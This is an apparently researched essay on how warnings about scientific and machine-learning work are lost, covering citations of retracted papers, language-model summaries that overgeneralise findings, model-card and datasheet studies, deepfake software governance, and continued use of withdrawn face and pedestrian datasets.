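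Citing works mention well-known retractions much more often. *The Lancet* partly retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that by 2018, 54 of 61 citing works mentioned a retraction. The table compares these results with some of the earlier counts that Hsiao and Schneider collected.

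| Retracted work | Citations examined | Share acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in PubMed | 13,252 passages | 5.4% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield's paper, 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% |
| Wakefield's paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

A finding's fame helps reduce citations after a retraction only if the retraction is well known too. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose a larger share of their citations after retraction than less cited ones. But in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025), retracted papers with heavy news or social media coverage gained citations after retraction. The paper's explanation is that many researchers had heard of the result but not of its retraction.

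More recent work shows little sign that the problem has gone away. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) still puts the share of citations that mention the retraction at 5.4%, although *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites research suggesting that the share is rising. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, randomly sampled 397 retracted papers from all fields and found that 212 (53%) had been cited a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and one paper had 637. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, 238 of 792 papers had more citations after retraction than before.

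The 5.4% figure understates the effect of retraction, because an author who hears of a retraction will usually just not cite the paper. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations* mentions an estimate that retraction cuts citations by about 60% compared with unretracted papers. On that estimate, if a paper would otherwise have received 100 more citations, about 60 would never appear, and about two of the remaining 40 would mention the retraction. The warning would then have affected about 62 citations, and the other 38 would not mention the retraction. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different samples, and some of the 60 authors may never have come across the paper because others had stopped citing it.

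### What retraction implies for weaker warnings

Caveats have no register or label comparable to those for retractions, and an author who cites a paper without repeating its limitations breaks no rule. Journals publish retraction notices, and the Retraction Watch database lists them. Even so, retracted papers are not always labelled. In one test that Hsiao and Schneider describe, PubMed labelled all 150 retracted papers as retracted, while another medical database labelled none. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found no clear label on any public version of 22 out of 120 papers.

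In other respects, a caveat reaches readers more easily than a retraction does. A retraction comes after publication, when people may already have saved the paper, taught it or built on it, and they have to find the notice separately. Withdrawn datasets have the same problem. A caveat is part of the paper, so every full copy includes it. A retraction also matters to almost anyone who relies on the paper's results, whereas a caveat about surveillance is irrelevant to someone who cites the same paper for a proof and may reasonably leave the caveat out.

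The retraction figures therefore don't measure what share of caveats survive citation. But so many authors miss or ignore a formal withdrawal they could look up in a minute that it is hard to believe they will routinely pass on a mild caution. Wakefield's paper suggests that a warning can survive citation if enough people repeat it, but few caveats will get that much publicity.

### Summaries by language models

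A builder who asks a language model about a paper may get a version that nobody has checked against the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of claims that were broader than the evidence: statements about a whole category instead of the people studied, past-tense results restated in the present tense, and findings turned into recommendations.

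In one case, the original authors concluded that a diabetes drug, at two specified doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

The table shows how often at least one of these broad claims appeared in the 100 medical abstracts and in newer models' summaries of them. It lists results separately for summaries made with a plain request and those made with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

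| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse at preserving the limits on a paper's claims. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the abstracts and any Claude model's summaries, but the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064), so it is weak evidence that the model preserved those limits.

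Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests new research for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. Press office summaries would probably have been a less demanding comparison. However, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that models and experts summarised a medical consensus statement about equally well. That result covers only one document, and a summary can score well overall but still leave out a limitation.

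Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that how much an overgeneralisation matters depends partly on the summary's purpose. The study counts changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" as an overgeneralisation, but many readers would hardly notice the difference. Omitting the dose or the patient group is more serious, because the reader no longer knows where the result stops applying.

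The models in that study are now old, but later experiments find related problems. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested whether models preserve the certainty of a text when they rewrite it, and found that most tended to raise it. In medical texts, this tendency grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase. Roughly the same thing happened to the muscle-disease hypothesis, but over years. Changing the prompt reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

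The two studies got different results when they made the models' output less random. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims at the least random setting. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, always choosing the most probable next word, which is nearly the same setting, increased the distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how widely a claim applies, while the other study measured how certain it sounds, so both results could be right, but a builder can't count on this setting to protect a caveat.

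Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested tools closer to what a builder might use to read papers. They gave 102 articles on a European weather pattern to two coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), and to Google's NotebookLM. Of the 84 articles that mentioned the pattern only in passing, the tools classified 40% to 79% as discussing it substantially. The researchers also told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but all three still overstated the agreement in the literature, and one wrote of "absolute consensus".

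The same tools were much better at copying. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for a supporting quotation from each article, the two coding agents copied every quotation they supplied word for word. A builder would probably do better to ask an agent for the exact text of a limitations section than for a summary of the risks.

An agent also needs access to the section. With a university library login, Codex found 82 of the 102 articles and Claude Code found 79, compared with 42 and 15 without one. An agent that reads only the abstract may get a more confident account than the full paper gives. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of about 14,000 articles. In six of the eight journals, the discussion section was the most cautious. The ratings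 come from one model, but the study was meant to examine how a model would interpret the text. Paywalls are less of an obstacle in machine learning, where the main conferences publish papers free of charge, but an agent can still stop at the abstract.

Models are also poor at recognising retractions from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, the answer was that the paper had not been retracted. Gracia's work suggests one reason. A public collection of scientific papers for training models contained about 12,200 retracted ones, and nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction for 79% of a sample of these.

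Gracia also tested whether labels help, using corrected passages of European Union law. When five models saw the original and corrected wording side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose it 99–100% of the time. The test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, and Gracia co-founded a company that works on this problem. Still, the result suggests that a warning is much more likely to have an effect if it is attached to the text the model reads. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose that AI literature tools report how much they have left out and how easily a reader could recover it.

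### Whether experts need the reminder

Some of these losses would be harmless if readers already knew the limits. A specialist in speech recognition doesn't need every paper to repeat that models sometimes invent words. Restating every limitation of every cited work would also make papers much longer.

Experts who write for other experts seem to think limits are worth repeating, judging by the *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries. However, researchers who know of a limit do not always pass it on. The laboratory behind the four most influential papers on beta amyloid in muscle had also published data that conflicted with the belief those papers supported. In later work, its researchers never cited one of the papers containing the conflicting data, although they cited other original data on the protein 104 times. People who relied on the laboratory's reviews would not have learned of the conflicting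 results there.

Readers also interpret unqualified sentences differently. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models understand statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and describes the three groups' interpretations as misaligned. An author may therefore leave out a qualification that colleagues would infer, without realising that other readers won't.

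The objection is most convincing for follow-up papers within a subfield, where authors and readers share the same background. It is much less convincing for products, because the engineers who add a speech model to a medical product may know the model's weaknesses, but the hospital that buys the product may have no one who knows them.

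## Whether builders notice and act on warnings in documentation

Even a builder who has the original documentation open may overlook a warning or read it without acting on it. Few researchers have tested how often this happens. The closest to a direct test is a small experiment in Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020).

### An experiment with datasheets

Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning, from students to engineers with up to 15 years' experience, and gave them all the same assignment. In it, a chain of jewellery shops wanted one model to detect faces in its shops and then another to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data, which Boyd had selected so that 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed people who appeared to be men. Boyd built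 several ethical problems into the assignment, including the privacy of shoppers and of the people in the photographs, the risk that the system would work worse for some groups, and the idea of acting against people before they had committed a crime.

Boyd randomly selected 11 participants to also receive a datasheet. It disclosed that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented to the use of their photographs. It did not mention the risks of using face recognition on shoppers.

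Each participant spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and planning an approach while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about the plan and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. The table shows when participants first mentioned an ethical problem.

| First mention of an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
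|---|---|---|
| During the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

During the task, 64% of the datasheet group noticed a problem, compared with 33% of the group without a datasheet. The groups were so small that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so the result is only suggestive. Of the seven people in the datasheet group who noticed a problem, four noticed their first one while reading the datasheet and three while looking at the photographs or the assignment. Four people without a datasheet also noticed a problem from the photographs or the assignment. This gives the result some support, because the datasheet seems to have added to what people would have noticed anyway.

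Boyd also writes in the abstract that engineers with datasheets noticed problems earlier. Here, "earlier" can only mean that more of them noticed problems before the interview, because Boyd could not reliably time when participants noticed. Some seemed to realise only gradually that something was wrong.

Passages without any ethical language prompted some of these realisations. One participant began to worry about skin tones while reading how the creators had sampled the photographs. Another dismissed much of the datasheet with remarks like "don't care", then reached an entry disclosing that nobody had analysed how using the data might affect the people in it, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". A third found it slightly reassuring that a datasheet existed at all, because it suggested someone had already discussed the concerns. That participant still read it critically, but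 a less careful builder might have stopped there.

The setting probably made people more likely to read the datasheet than they would be at work, because they were in a recorded session with only a few documents to look at. Ten of the 11 opened it, although Boyd had worried that some wouldn't and had planned for rebalancing the groups. Even in that setting, three of them exclaimed at its length and looked at something else before coming back. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants in both groups may have been unusually alert to problems involving race and policing.

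By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had mentioned at least one problem. They evidently knew enough to recognise a problem, but most had not thought to look for one during the task. The only participant who never mentioned a problem had a datasheet but did not read it. Boyd suggests that employers could ask engineers about ethical issues, preferably at irregular intervals so that answering "no" does not become a habit.

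### From noticing to acting

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a datasheet changes what people do. Too few participants made decisions during the task for Boyd to compare the groups, so most of the evidence comes from the interviews. All four participants who considered looking for a different dataset had a datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing more about where the data came from may have given them the confidence to reject it. But the only participant who considered stopping the project did not have a datasheet, and neither did four of the six who wanted a person to check the system's output.

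Noticing a problem did not always lead to a good remedy. Two participants, one from each group, considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people to make the data more diverse. The one with a datasheet then decided this was "probably not a great idea", because facial features differ too. Many participants were concerned about privacy or consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. One participant in the datasheet group thought the shops should accept more false alarms to catch more thieves, though a cautious builder would probably recommend the opposite.

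These plans were all for an imaginary client. Nobody had to tell a manager that the project would be late because the data was unsuitable, so the experiment may overstate how readily engineers would reject a dataset at work.

### Adding cards to models that lacked them

Liang and colleagues studied real behaviour in an experiment on Hugging Face, but they measured only downloads. They looked among the 5,000 most downloaded models for those with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards for 42 of these models. The cards averaged 597 words, and each took about 40 minutes to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as controls.

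Their difference-in-differences regression was

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its own average before the upload. T is 1 for models that received a new card and 0 for controls, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before it. Both groups therefore average 1 before the upload, so β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0. β₂ is the change among the controls. β₃ is the additional change among models with new cards, which is the estimated effect of a card.

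| Batch | Change with a new card (95% confidence interval) | Change among controls |
|---|---|---|
| First, 26 models | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second, 16 models | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

In the first batch, β₃ was practically zero (about −0.002). In the second batch, the increase relative to the controls was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Downloads rose by an average of about 12% across all 42 models, before subtracting any change among the controls.

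Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls went through it too. The same person wrote all the cards, and the batches were only a week apart. The results may therefore differ because of chance or differences between the models, and the researchers call for larger randomised studies.

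Even if cards increase downloads, this does not show that they make builders more careful. The new cards were complete documents, and the experiment did not separate the effect of warnings from the effect of a card's other usual contents, such as a description of the model and instructions for running it. Clear instructions could easily attract more users than a limitations section puts off.

More downloads could mean more misuse. If downloads rise by 29% and the share of users who misuse the model stays the same, misuse also rises by 29%. That share would have to fall by about 22% to keep total misuse unchanged. The cards may instead have helped people with suitable projects find the right model, in which case most of the new users would be harmless. The download figures fit either explanation.

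### What model cards contain now

Nearly all of the most popular models now have model cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Anyone can download and modify these open-weight models.

| Documentation | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
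| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

In 2022, most of the popular model cards that Liang and colleagues examined had no limitations section, and the share of all cards with one was falling. Coverage has probably improved since then, but this is hard to measure because Liang and colleagues looked for particular sections, whereas Chae and colleagues searched for words connected with safety. Such a search counts passing mentions as well as useful warnings. Chae and colleagues found words about information security in the documentation of 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards in 256, and about harmful bias in 183.

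Many of the warnings are too vague to act on. Chae and colleagues describe model cards that state that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developers tested it, how it failed, or what makes failure more likely. The same warning would apply to almost any language model, so a builder learns little from it about the one they are using.

Some builders will also miss rules that do exist. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, so a builder could read the full pages of nearly a hundred popular models without learning that the developer had forbidden certain uses.

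Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related words in its documentation (R² below 0.01, so one explained less than 1% of the variation in the other). The number of these words varied much more by developer, with Meta and Google using many and Alibaba relatively few.

Wu and colleagues found that popular models tend to have longer cards. The median length was 451 words for the most downloaded tenth of their models, compared with 234 for the least downloaded 80%. This is compatible with Chae and colleagues' finding that, among the leading models, more thorough safety documentation does not go with more downloads. Wu and colleagues counted words of every kind and compared popular models with obscure ones, while Chae and colleagues compared the most popular models with one another.

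If many builders chose models partly for the quality of their warnings, we might expect some relation even among the top 500. The lack of one suggests that better warnings attract few additional users, although differences in price and performance could easily hide a modest effect. Wu and colleagues cannot settle the question because they did not measure warnings across their full dataset. In their keyword check of 18 popular cards, 12 mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

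### Why developers write vague warnings

Interviews with developers help explain the vagueness. For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on open platforms. One had written at length about ethical considerations but never received any feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another, whose team had tested its model for offensive output, thought that users approved of such sections but "don't find it necessary". A third said that people who wanted to use his model often skipped the documentation and asked him about the model on Discord.

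These accounts come from people who write documentation. Tang and colleagues did not interview people who only use models, and a builder who heeds a warning has little reason to tell its author. But developers who believe nobody reads their warnings will put less effort into them, even if that belief is wrong. Some of the developers also disliked reading documentation themselves. One found long model cards too time-consuming and preferred to learn by experimenting with the model.

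Developers also tended to document whatever was easiest to measure. One had tested his model for bias with a well-known benchmark because it was simple to run and let him compare the result with other models' scores. He did not report how often the model hallucinated, since he rarely saw companies using benchmarks for that. Another considered bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document because they vary between cultures. He also asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. A third, at a start-up, thought his company could probably measure hallucinations but had decided to focus on efficiency, which was easier to market.

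Developers usually needed help to write specific warnings. In one case, an organisation's ethics team tried to make a model produce offensive content and helped write the section on risks. One of the more thorough cards that Tang and colleagues collected disclosed that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked. A company building a health product could test for this and block it. By contrast, another developer's team wrote one disclaimer and pasted it into every card, so that people would know "we are not liable for anything".

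Dataset documentation has similar problems. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for teams to understand the data. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet template. The participants often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. They also did not connect the questions with responsible AI, although Gebru and colleagues had designed datasheets partly to make creators reflect. A creator who treats a datasheet as a technical form may still record facts that alert a reader, as happened in Boyd's experiment,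 but is less likely to reconsider the dataset.

### Who should prevent misuse

Developers write weak warnings partly because they disagree about whether misuse is their responsibility. The disagreement is especially clear among people who make software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a project that makes free deepfake software. Its leaders had posted a prominent statement that the software was for ethical uses, and not for changing faces without consent.

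Project members gave several reasons why they could not or should not do much more:

- The software is free for any use. The free software movement calls this "Freedom 0", and the project's licence guarantees it.
- The software is a tool, and its users are responsible for what they make with it. One member argued that nobody blames the people who make paint for an offensive painting.
- Deepfakes are inevitable. If this project closed, people would use one of its competitors.
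- Restrictions would not work. Anyone could remove a filter from the public code, and users might then move to a copy of the project without any ethical rules.

The argument from freedom goes back to the origins of the free software movement. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) reports that Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation after finding that he couldn't repair his own printer because he couldn't edit its software. Letting developers control how people use software would give developers back some of the power that the movement was trying to take from them. The article acknowledges that an open-source licence also removes a developer's control over harmful uses.

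Still, the project's leaders had chosen that licence themselves, though changing it later would have been difficult because many anonymous contributors would have had to consent. In a talk about the study, the technologist Coraline Ada Ehmke asks whether such justifications are "comforting fictions" that separate developers from the effects of their work.

The claim of inevitability also conflicts with the project's purpose. One of its leaders wanted to make a difficult area of computer science as accessible as possible. If the project makes deepfakes easier for artists to create, it probably makes them easier for abusers too, so it is hard to argue that the software makes no difference to them.

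A restriction can be useful even if some people can get around it. One member pointed out that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly "just want the end result" and have little interest in how the software works. A filter that only a good programmer could remove might stop many of them. A written warning is much weaker because ignoring it takes no skill.

Widder and colleagues distinguish between harms from how developers implement a system and harms from how people use it. Openness helps reduce implementation harms because anyone can inspect the code and report a fault, but it makes harms from use worse because people with harmful aims can use the same code. The distinction also applies to caveats, since builders who want a product to work have a reason to read about its faults, while people who intend to deceive others learn nothing from a statement that deception is wrong.

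The case for making users responsible is stronger for general-purpose models, because developers cannot foresee every use. One developer told Tang and colleagues that he could define the proper use of a model he had built to detect empathy in text, but not of a large language model. Another advised users to recheck his models' quality in their own application. This is good advice, because performance depends on the setting, which only the user knows.

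Developers know things that users would find difficult or expensive to discover, such as what the training data contained and how the model failed in tests. If users are to be responsible for misuse, they need this information, which is a reason to write more specific warnings. Yet some developers used user responsibility to justify writing less. One, who said "the documentation doesn't prevent any risk," worried that documenting appropriate uses could make him liable for inappropriate ones. He wanted a licence under which he accepted no responsibility.

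Developers can also leave the problem to people earlier in the chain. One developer who worked with open models and published datasets saw no need to report bias, because the data was available and other people were probably examining it. Bias will go untested if the original developer and the next builder each rely on the other to test for it.

Websites that host models and code can also intervene. Google removed the deepfake project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, put it behind a login page. The project's leaders then posted their public statements. GitHub removed the login requirement on condition that they adopt a code of conduct. Outside pressure thus helped produce the warning, but the leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and apparently faced no such restrictions. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes similar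 inconsistency. After users complained, GitHub quickly removed some models for violating its acceptable use policy but left a well-known face-swapping project online.

The project's leaders thought refusing technical support was their best means of control. The software was difficult to use, so banning people who asked for help making pornography gave the leaders' written rules some force. Widder and colleagues conclude that these efforts were having clear effects, but their evidence is mainly that users they interviewed supported the rules and thought the leaders were doing all they could. One leader sometimes saw in crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, but ignored it because the reports helped him fix bugs. Another acknowledged that refusing support works only if people admit what they are making, and said "they're not going to tell us".

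## Disclaimers on datasets and the withdrawal of datasets

Researchers normally name their datasets in their papers, whereas people who make deepfakes don't have to disclose their software. The papers therefore give some evidence of what happened after a dataset's creators warned against a use or withdrew the data.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, followed three image datasets of people. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, has more than 13,000 photographs from news articles, for testing whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft released in 2016, has about ten million pictures of nearly 100,000 people. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, has video from Duke University's campus, for testing systems that follow people from one camera to the next.

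Peng and colleagues listed derivatives of each dataset, then collected papers that cited the originals or the derivatives. They sampled about 20% of the papers for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC and 400 of the 7,732 for LFW, for a total of 946 different papers. One of them read every paper and recorded which data, if any, its authors had used. Fewer than half of the papers had used any of the data, so counting citations would have greatly overstated use. The researchers probably missed some derivatives, and they could not see unpublished uses.

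### A disclaimer on a popular test

The Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dataset had no licence and, for its first twelve years, no disclaimer. In 2019 its creators added a warning to its home page that the collection had very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnic groups barely appeared. They wrote that nobody should conclude from LFW that an algorithm is "suitable for any commercial purpose", and directed readers to the face-recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Unlike most model cards, the warning explained both what was wrong with an LFW score and where to find a better test.

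Peng and colleagues then found four companies advertising their systems' performance on LFW. One claimed 99.88% accuracy and named LFW as the source. This is weak evidence that the companies ignored the disclaimer, because the researchers did not count such advertisements before and after the disclaimer appeared. They were also unsure whether the creators had meant to discourage advertising. A company can quote a score without concluding that its product is fit for sale, though its customers may well draw that conclusion.

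The disclaimer also came late. Only three of the 38 results that LFW's website listed before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 it added after 2016. The best accuracy on one version of the test was 84.5% in 2010 and later reached 99.9%. In 2007 a warning about commercial use might have seemed unnecessary because the software was too inaccurate to sell. Companies were already used to reporting their scores by the time there was an obvious reason to write one.

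### Use after withdrawal

Dataset creators who think a disclaimer is too weak can withdraw, or deprecate, the dataset. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) examined 14 well-known or controversial datasets of people and found that 11 were no longer available.

MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC both went offline in 2019, after an investigation by the artist Adam Harvey and reporting by the *Financial Times*. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) describes how the "celebrities" in Microsoft's dataset included journalists, academics and prominent critics of face recognition. The creators of DukeMTMC had broken the terms of their ethics approval by filming outdoors and releasing the video without protections. Companies with links to mass surveillance had used both datasets in research.

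Researchers continued to use them. The table shows how often Peng and colleagues found each dataset in their sample of papers from 2020.

| Route | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Model trained on the data | 26 | 0 |
| Total uses | 54 | 73 |

Since this was a 20% sample, the full collection of papers probably contained about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC that year. Some of the researchers had no doubt started work before the withdrawals, or already had a paper under review. The study also does not estimate how much the datasets would have been used without the withdrawals, so it shows that the withdrawals did not stop use, but not how much they reduced it.

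Peng and colleagues distinguish two ways that withdrawing a dataset can reduce harm. It can make the data unavailable, and it can signal that using the data is no longer acceptable, which gives conferences grounds to refuse papers that use it.

Copies or derivatives of both datasets stayed online after the withdrawals. A copy of MS-Celeb-1M appeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, less than two months after Microsoft took the dataset down. Harvey counted 44 downloads of that copy by 10 June 2019. Peng and colleagues found five derived datasets that still offered its pictures and 20 code repositories that offered models trained on them. For a competition at a leading computer-vision conference in October 2019, the organisers supplied a 25-gigabyte download of its faces, and Huawei put up part of the prize money. The original DukeMTMC video was harder to find, but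 DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative made of cropped images for recognising the same pedestrian in different places, was still online and accounted for 63 of the 73 uses.

The withdrawals inconvenienced some people. On Reddit, a student writing a thesis said they were "stuck" without DukeMTMC and asked if anyone had a copy. Someone else mentioned the privacy investigation and asked for another source or a different dataset.

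The withdrawals also gave researchers little reason to stop using the data. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which gave nobody an ethical reason to stop using it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's page simply disappeared. Even some of Microsoft's researchers seem not to have been deterred. Harvey found that in November 2019 they published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and released a smaller version of the dataset with it.

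These cases were fairly typical. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that their creators had wholly or partly withdrawn. Only the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images publicly asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Some researchers used it anyway, including the NeurIPS authors whose ethics reviewer objected. A plain request is therefore not enough, though it may still work better than making no request. It was also unclear whether the request covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets based on Tiny Images, which stayed in use.

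### Warnings that disappear with the data

When Microsoft and Duke took down their dataset pages, they also removed the terms of use. Microsoft's licence had prohibited redistributing MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. After the takedown, people could still get the images from several places, but Peng and colleagues could find the licence only in a web archive.

Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators who withdraw a dataset replace it with a permanent notice explaining why they withdrew it and what users should do. They also propose a central register of these notices. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends a similar permanent page. Creators sometimes abandon a dataset or have reasons not to criticise it, so *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes also allowing government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations to publish lists of data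 that people should no longer use.

Even a good notice might go unread. None of the 38 datasets and derivatives that Peng and colleagues tracked had a permanent identifier, and only six of the 60 papers they checked linked to the data. Some authors wrote "DukeMTMC" when their figures matched DukeMTMC-ReID, and others used a "cleaned" MS-Celeb-1M without saying which of several versions they meant. Readers who cannot tell which dataset a paper used will have trouble finding out whether that dataset has been withdrawn.

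There is also an argument for keeping withdrawn data available to some people. The researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen have pointed out that outsiders need to be able to study datasets that have shaped systems in everyday use. Supervised access might allow this, while a withdrawal notice alone would not.

### Which derivatives kept the restriction

The terms of MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and ImageNet (a large general collection of labelled pictures) allowed only non-commercial use. Peng and colleagues checked whether people who released derivatives kept this restriction.

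| Derivatives | Kept the restriction | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from DukeMTMC | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Datasets from MS-Celeb-1M | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Repositories of models trained on ImageNet | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Repositories of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M | 3 of 21 | 14% |

Of the 18 repositories that dropped the MS-Celeb-1M restriction, nine had a licence that allowed commercial use and nine had no licence. A company that found one of the licensed repositories would have seen permission to sell products based on the model, and perhaps no sign that Microsoft had limited the pictures to research.

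The numbers are small, but two explanations are plausible. DukeMTMC's licence required people who made derivatives to share them on the same terms. Microsoft's licence prohibited sharing derivatives, and after 2019 few people would have seen it. Many developers also believe that a licence on data does not cover a model trained on that data. In one of 14 online discussions that Peng and colleagues found, a commenter wrote that more or less everyone assumes this, because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient".

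The derivatives of DukeMTMC kept its non-commercial restriction in full, but they were still used in surveillance research. The restriction did not address the main hazard, because it permits a university or a police force to use the data in ways that many of the people in the video would object to.

### Conference rules against withdrawn data

Conferences can warn against using withdrawn datasets when the creators do not. In November 2021, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, added advice on withdrawn datasets to its *Author Guidelines* and *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021). Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, lists DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M as examples of data that papers should generally avoid. Authors may still use such data if they see no other way to make a fair comparison with earlier work, but they have to justify it in detail.

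The same page forbids reviewers from demanding results on a withdrawn dataset. Researchers usually show that a method is better by testing it on the same data as earlier methods, so an author who avoided DukeMTMC-ReID for ethical reasons might otherwise have lost marks for leaving out a standard comparison. Naming the derivative also helps, because it was still online and a researcher could easily have thought it acceptable.

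NeurIPS tells authors not to use a dataset that its original author has taken down, except to audit or criticise it, and keeps a list of datasets known to have been taken down. The exception partly addresses Crawford and Paglen's concern.

Peng and colleagues' sample ends in 2020, before CVPR's advice, so it cannot show whether such rules work. The rules also bind only people who submit papers. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, examined 311 machine-learning repositories on GitHub and concluded that developers who use public datasets risk violating licences, and they count continued use of withdrawn data as a violation. A developer who downloads a ready-made face-recognition model may not know that it was trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

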